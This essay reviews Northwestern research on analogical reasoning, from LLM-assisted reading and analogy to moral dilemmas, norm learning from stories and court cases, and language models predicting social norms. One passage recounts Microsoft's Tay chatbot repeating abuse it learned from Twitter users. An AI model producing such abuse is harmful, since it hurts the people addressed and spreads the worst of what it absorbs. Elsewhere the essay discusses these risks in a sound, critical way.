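They illustrate the middle of this continuum with a program that learns to interpret questions. From the question "What states border Texas" and its answer, the program builds a small "query case", which has conditions and a conclusion, much like a rule. It can then apply the same case twice to answer a question about states that border states that border Nevada. Unlike a strict rule, a query case can contribute its conclusion when enough, but not all, of its conditions match. The researchers report that this kind of learning needs fewer examples than other machine learning methods,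 but they are not comparing it with hand-written rules there.

The continuum is a good answer to the objection that a case that looks like a rule must be one, since cases and rules differ in how the program applies them. It gives less support to the original appeal to experience, because a teacher who types in microstories supplies the abstract knowledge ready-made.

Companions still use some rules, including grammar rules to parse sentences. Forbus and colleagues leave open whether this is an engineering convenience or something a mind-like system needs. They also ask whether a well-established generalization might eventually turn into a rule with explicit variables. In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, a later paper, Blass and Forbus tried both using analogy to apply what the system had learned and converting it into rules.

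### Language models as readers

Vocabulary and grammar were the main reason Blass and Forbus could not attempt more COPA questions. The Northwestern group has since tried to ease the problem with language models. *Combining Analogy with Language Models for Knowledge Extraction* (Ribeiro and Forbus, 2021) combined the Companion with BERT, an early language model, to extract commonsense facts from web text after a few examples. *Using Large Language Models in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2023) proposes having a language model simplify text before the Companion reads it.

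*LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, 2025) tested that idea on everyday scientific statements such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality." The system had to identify the quantities in each statement and say whether each went up or down. Phi-4, a relatively small language model, helped the Companion's rule-based reader in two ways. It rephrased statements as simple comparisons, such as "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles," and it helped add meanings for comparative adjectives to the rule-based reader's dictionary. If the dictionary had no suitable entry for "closer", the system looked at "close", then at the opposite, "farther", and then at "far", and asked Phi-4 whether each meaning it found was relevant.

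From 282 training statements the system built 28 new dictionary entries, all of which the researchers judged reasonable. They then tested each version on 81 other statements. The overall score gives equal weight to finding a quantity and getting its direction right, with partial credit for a near match:

| Reader | Quantities found (%) | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion's reader alone | 16.05 | 11.78 |
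| With new dictionary entries | 22.33 | 17.44 |
| With rephrased statements | 26.60 | 22.62 |
| With both | 34.67 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 87.88 |

Phi-4's help raised the reader's score to more than two and a half times its original level, but Phi-4 alone scored far higher. Phi-4's simplifications sometimes made sentences worse. The reader could already handle "More people need more resources", but Phi-4 turned it into "People that are more in number need more resources than people."

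Lian and Forbus still see reasons to keep the symbolic reader. People can inspect and correct its output, and its terms belong to the Companion's knowledge base. Phi-4 often used terms with no direct counterpart there, and once combined several quantities into one label, "speed-erosion-availability-water". This is a serious defect for analogy because SME depends on a shared vocabulary. The test data had also been public for years, so Phi-4 may have seen it in training. But a symbolic reader that misses about two thirds of the quantities, even with help, would give an analogy program little to compare.

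*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes YARN, a system that looks for the story most analogous to a given one. A language model alone processes the text, dividing each story into short event phrases and then describing the events more abstractly. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload", with the label "struggle". A separate program then pairs the events of two stories one to one. It scores each pair by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of phrases, so the stories don't need a shared vocabulary.

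The researchers tested YARN with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 360 four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25 percent. When YARN mapped the original event phrases, it got only 17 percent with Qwen and 16 percent with Llama. Using the abstractions raised accuracy to 46 and 45 percent. When the researchers gave the same models the event phrases and asked them to do the mapping themselves, they reached at most 41 and 28 percent. Some of YARN's lead came from how this comparison was set up, since Qwen got 44 percent when it worked from ordinary text and considered each story's message.

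YARN did less well on a set of 1,096 longer questions, each with two candidate stories. When the correct story differed on the surface from the original, YARN's best scores in the main comparison were 47 percent with Qwen and 46 percent with Llama, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Khojasteh and colleagues trace some errors to the embeddings, which can rate "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because they share words. SME requires relations to match, which guards against this kind of mistake if the reader has represented reward and rejection as different relations.

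Qwen first beat chance in every category of these longer questions when the system reduced each story to a single abstract phrase, which left two phrases to compare and no structure to map. YARN also stops once it has chosen a story. Unlike analogical chaining, it does not carry facts from one story into another or use them to retrieve a third.

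## Can a machine learn social norms this way?

In his 2016 doctoral proposal, Blass planned a program that would learn one person's moral norms, or standards of right and wrong, from stories. It would extend MoralDM, the Northwestern group's program for moral dilemmas, and work as follows:

1. The user tells the program a story with a moral point. Suppose that Tom drops a brick on Mark, and Mark later slashes Tom's tyres.
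2. The program uses analogical chaining to fill in what the story leaves unsaid. If it infers that the brick hurt Mark and made him unhappy, it can connect the tyres to the brick and treat the story as one about revenge.
3. It gathers stories on similar themes from other people, and the user picks out those that illustrate the same principle. The rest serve as near misses, which help to mark where the principle stops applying.
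4. SAGE, the program that merges similar cases, builds a generalization from the stories.
5. For each story, the program predicts which actions are right or wrong and compares its predictions with the user's own labels.

Learning ends when the predictions consistently match the labels and the core facts of the generalization stop changing. The program then applies what it has learned to new situations by analogy.

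### The case against writing moral rules by hand

Blass argued that people's norms vary too much for programmers to encode everyone's. Users could not do it themselves, because they may lack the technical skill or not understand their own morals well enough to state them. Moral rules also conflict, so a program with one rule about keeping promises and another about preventing harm needs a third for promises that would hurt someone. Blass expected a program without rules for every such trade-off to freeze. He thought analogy could avoid this if the program found a good case to reason from.

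The variety of norms and the limits of users are stronger arguments against rules that programmers write in advance than against rules that a program learns or a user states in ordinary English. The argument from conflict applies to rules from any source, but later work by Forbus's group weakened it.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a Companion-based chat program that learns users' privacy norms from plain English and applies them with explicit logic. By default, it shares nothing about a user. A permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader ban, and a later ban that covers everything in the permission cancels that permission. If a ban covers only part of what the user has permitted, the ban applies to that part, whichever came first.

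In one test, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. It responded correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which the researchers built to cover the possible kinds of conflict.

So a program can have conflicting rules without getting stuck. But the dialogues were only about sharing preferences, where refusing is a safe way to settle a conflict. Blass also wanted a program that could choose when every option was bad, and favoring caution does not help much there.

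### Two bombs and eight dilemmas

The plan rested on an experiment that Blass and Forbus published in 2015, with dilemmas from a study by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich. In two of them, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests:

- Someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest.
- Someone could throw another guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine.

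Most people in the original study accepted the first action and rejected the second, although each would kill one person and save nine. The principle of double effect accounts for the difference. It permits harm that is a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but forbids harm used as the means of preventing it. Throwing the bomb outside would save the nine even if the patio were empty, whereas the second action saves them only by killing someone.

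The bomb dilemmas are a hard test for analogy because they come in pairs that are alike in almost everything except the relation that decides the answer. Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas in four pairs, so each dilemma had three others that could serve as good precedents and four that could mislead, including the one it was paired with. They tested each dilemma with every possible selection of the other seven as training cases, and took the majority judgement in the original study as the right answer.

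They compared four ways of finding a precedent. These were the results when the program had all seven training cases:

| Where the program looked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Generalizations only | 100% |
| Generalizations and single cases | 100% |
| Single cases only | 75% |
| Every stored case, compared exhaustively with SME | 100% |

Searching the generalizations matched the exhaustive comparison at every library size, without running SME on the whole memory. Blass and Forbus think this worked because merging removes details such as whether the danger is a bomb or a trolley.

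Searching single cases was nearly perfect with four training cases, then got worse as more were added. In their supplement, Blass and Forbus explain that MAC/FAC returns at most three cases, and the program searches only once more if it rejects them all. Two searches cover nearly everything when there are four cases, but with seven, the misleading cases can crowd out the good ones. The researchers expected accuracy to rise steadily with larger libraries, so the fall to 75 percent may happen only with very small ones.

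### How much the analogies contributed

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues built the original MoralDM in 2008. When its rules and analogies gave different answers, it followed the rules. The 2015 version decided by analogy, but it first used hand-written rules to work out the morally relevant facts: how many people each option affected, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether an option violated a protected value, such as the belief that killing is wrong whatever the consequences.

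The researchers also added the right choice and a justification to each solved case. For the bomb on the patio, the justification included that the harm was not the means of preventing the greater harm. Blass and Forbus compare this to parents who tell a child that an action is right and explain why.

Finally, a consistency check rejected any analogy that contradicted a fact the program already had. Using the patio case to justify throwing a guest onto the bomb would imply that the harm was not a means. The rules had already established that it was, so the program would reject the analogy. The program could give only the right answer or no answer, so a score of 75 percent means that it failed to answer two of the eight dilemmas.

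Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. No rule stated the principle, but they had supplied the distinction between means and side effects and included it in the justifications. The experiment is better evidence that merging cases helps a program find the right precedent than that a program can discover a moral principle from stories. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary.

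In 2017 Blass and colleagues used these moral generalizations to test their confidence formula. The program gave the moral decision a confidence score of about 0.02 and an incidental detail, the form the harm took, a score of 0.005. With a single case in place of the generalization, both would have scored 0.014. Generalizing therefore gave the decision four times the score of the detail. This follows from the formula, because the decision had a probability of 1 in the generalization and the detail had a lower one. They did not test whether the program made better moral choices.

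### Was the norm learner ever built?

The researchers appear never to have built the full learner, though they tested some of its parts separately. The COPA experiments tested chaining, but not on moral judgements. The MoralDM experiment did cover moral judgements, but it did not use chaining. Its answers were those given by a majority of participants, so it could not show whether a program can learn an individual's norms. None of these experiments had a user tell moral stories and correct the program's predictions.

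The chapters of Blass's 2023 dissertation do not include the norm learner. In the acknowledgements, Blass thanks Forbus for supporting a path that "took on a new form more than twice."

Taylor Olson, another of Forbus's doctoral students, continued the work on norms. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), Olson and Forbus taught a program norms through direct instruction in English. They left learning from stories to future work, so the proposal's questions remain open, including whether SAGE can capture moral subtleties and how the program would find the right common sense units to fill in a story.

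### Whose norms should the machine learn?

Blass and Forbus defend learning from individuals with an example about a self-driving car. The car is approaching a one-lane bridge at speed when a child runs in front of it after a ball. It cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. Blass and Forbus argue that two decent people might choose differently, and that each person's car should follow that person's choice rather than the engineers'. They expect manufacturers to make the car just brake, because that carries the least legal liability.

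Blass and Forbus make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who should not be able to program machines to advance their own agendas in ways that harm others. The exception is reasonable, but it requires someone other than the user to decide which norms are unacceptable, and the proposed learning procedure doesn't provide for this. The example also gives only the passenger, not the child, a choice about the child's life. One could reply that people already follow their consciences within legal limits and that cars could do the same, but a car would then need those limits as well as its passenger's norms.

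Similarly, a norm learner could accept a cruel norm from a bad teacher as easily as the commonsense program accepted the false story about the ship. The proposed test for ending the lessons would not catch this, because it only measures agreement with the user. A cruel user's program would pass once it reliably predicted cruel judgements. Stories from other people would not correct it either, because the user decides which ones count.

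Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that any system that learns its norms only from other people depends on luck. The paper's main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Microsoft took it down on the day of its release, after it began repeating abuse. Olson argues that removing bad examples from the training data is not enough, because the system will always encounter more.

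Olson's remedy is to separate conventions from basic moral norms. A machine has to learn from others that people wear suits to business meetings, but it should know that harming people is wrong whether or not others agree, so its designers should build such principles in as axioms. To test this, Olson would train a system on ordinary judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. The system should change its judgements about conventions but not about basic moral norms. Blass's learner would probably fail this test, because SAGE counts how often facts occur and has no mechanism for protecting some of them from new evidence.

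Someone still has to choose the axioms. Olson concedes that building them in gives the designers a higher status than the machine's other teachers, but replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. Such principles also leave many choices open, however. A ban on harming people does not settle what the car at the bridge should do, since both options kill someone. Built-in limits could protect a learner from its worst teachers, but the learner would still need another source of guidance for choices like that one. Olson's later thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, includes a moral reasoner for deciding which norms a machine can safely adopt from others.

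### From moral stories to court cases

Court cases gave Blass a public supply of stories with judgements attached. He and Forbus collected Illinois cases and rewrote the facts in simplified English for the Companion to read. Their 2023 experiment used 100 cases of assault, battery and trespass. The court had found someone liable in 71 of them.

SAGE's usual method did not work on the court cases. It merges cases whose SME score passes a threshold, and the scores were low because the cases had no causal or similar links between the events and the verdict. Blass and Forbus report in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022) that SAGE merged only 3 of 29 trespass cases at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.01 it merged more, but the generalizations did not capture what makes something a trespass.

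Two of the cases show the difficulty. In one, the plaintiff rode a motorcycle into a bank's parking lot at night, hit a chain and died. In the other, the defendant destroyed a fence on the plaintiff's land, and the plaintiff's father later died. The trespasser was the plaintiff in the first case and the defendant in the second, but SME paired the two plaintiffs because both owned something. The deaths in the two cases also contributed to the error.

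Blass and Forbus solved part of the problem by hiding the verdict of each new case. The program merged the case with a stored one only if the analogy between them would have predicted that verdict. The same solution might work for the earlier plan. A user's moral stories might also lack the justifications that the researchers had added to the dilemmas in 2015, but the user would supply a verdict on each story.

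Blass and Forbus then compared several ways of applying what the program had learned. One drew an analogy directly from the most similar case or generalization. Another used only schemas, the researchers' term for generalizations of cases where someone was liable. If the analogy predicted only liability, the program concluded that the new case had every necessary element. If it predicted other facts too, the program treated them as missing elements and found no liability. The last method turned the schemas into logical rules.

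These are the numbers of cases each method got right with its first answer, when that answer had to be completely correct:

| Method | All cases (100) | Liable (71) | Not liable (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules made from schemas | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| Analogy to schemas, no extra facts allowed | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Analogy to schemas, two extra facts allowed | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| Direct analogy | 17 | 14 | 3 |
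| legalBERT | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-J | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The last two are language models, and both are weak by current standards. legalBERT had an easier task because it only had to choose among four answers.

Rules did best, but about half of their correct answers were cases where no one was liable. The researchers counted such a case as correct whenever the rules failed to establish liability, so a program with no rules would have scored 29, one more than the strictest form of analogy to schemas. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that this way of scoring may inflate the results.

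The analogy methods did much better when the program could check its answer against the real verdict and try again, up to six times. Direct analogy then solved 46 cases, and analogy to schemas up to 58. GPT-J solved 52 with six tries. No one can check answers this way in a new case, but the results suggest that memory often held a useful precedent that the program did not retrieve first. The rules avoided this problem because the program tried all of them, while the analogy methods had to choose one precedent at a time.

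These results support part of Blass's argument against hand-coded rules, because the program learned its rules from cases. They give less support to applying norms by analogy, because the program did better on its first answer after it turned its generalizations into rules. They also concern Illinois law, which applies to everyone in the state, so they do not test whether a program can learn norms that differ from person to person.

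### What language models add

Language models now learn many ordinary norms from text, without anyone teaching them story by story. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate various behaviours were in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview. They also had models predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5 did better than 97.8 percent of participants.

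The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own opinions. The models also made similar mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people gave it 6.43. Still, a machine no longer needs a teacher for most widely shared American norms. Blass's method would have to prove useful for norms that are personal or new, which predicting a group's average does not test.

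*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares examples with written rules directly. The researchers gave open language models either a long, detailed safety code or a short general rule with example cases. The models handled harmful requests better with the examples. Training on examples also worked better than training on the detailed code, and made the models more likely to help with harmless requests. This agrees with Blass's view that long lists of rules are brittle. But the models were still given a general rule alongside the cases, and the norms came from developers, not individual users.

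A machine may need to learn reasons as well as examples. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training its Claude models on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching them to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. The justifications that Blass and Forbus added to their solved dilemmas served a similar purpose, although their program copied these reasons by analogy rather than producing its own.

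Learning an unfamiliar norm by watching others is still difficult for language models. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a group of other models that followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The group never explained the rule and shared its reasoning only with those who obeyed it. A newcomer whose only aid was a memory of past exchanges mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a strong Claude model. Adding a separate component to look for norms helped, but the results varied greatly with the kind of rule and the model.

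The models also copied habits that had nothing to do with the rule. In one experiment, the group enforced the use of a particular symbol, and its members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One model treated all four as required. SAGE would gradually discount a habit that only some examples shared, but it would keep one that appeared in all of them. Blass's near misses could help, because a user could reject a story that had the habit but not the norm. Wynn and colleagues tried something similar by having models compare accepted replies with ones the group had refused to answer. This reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.
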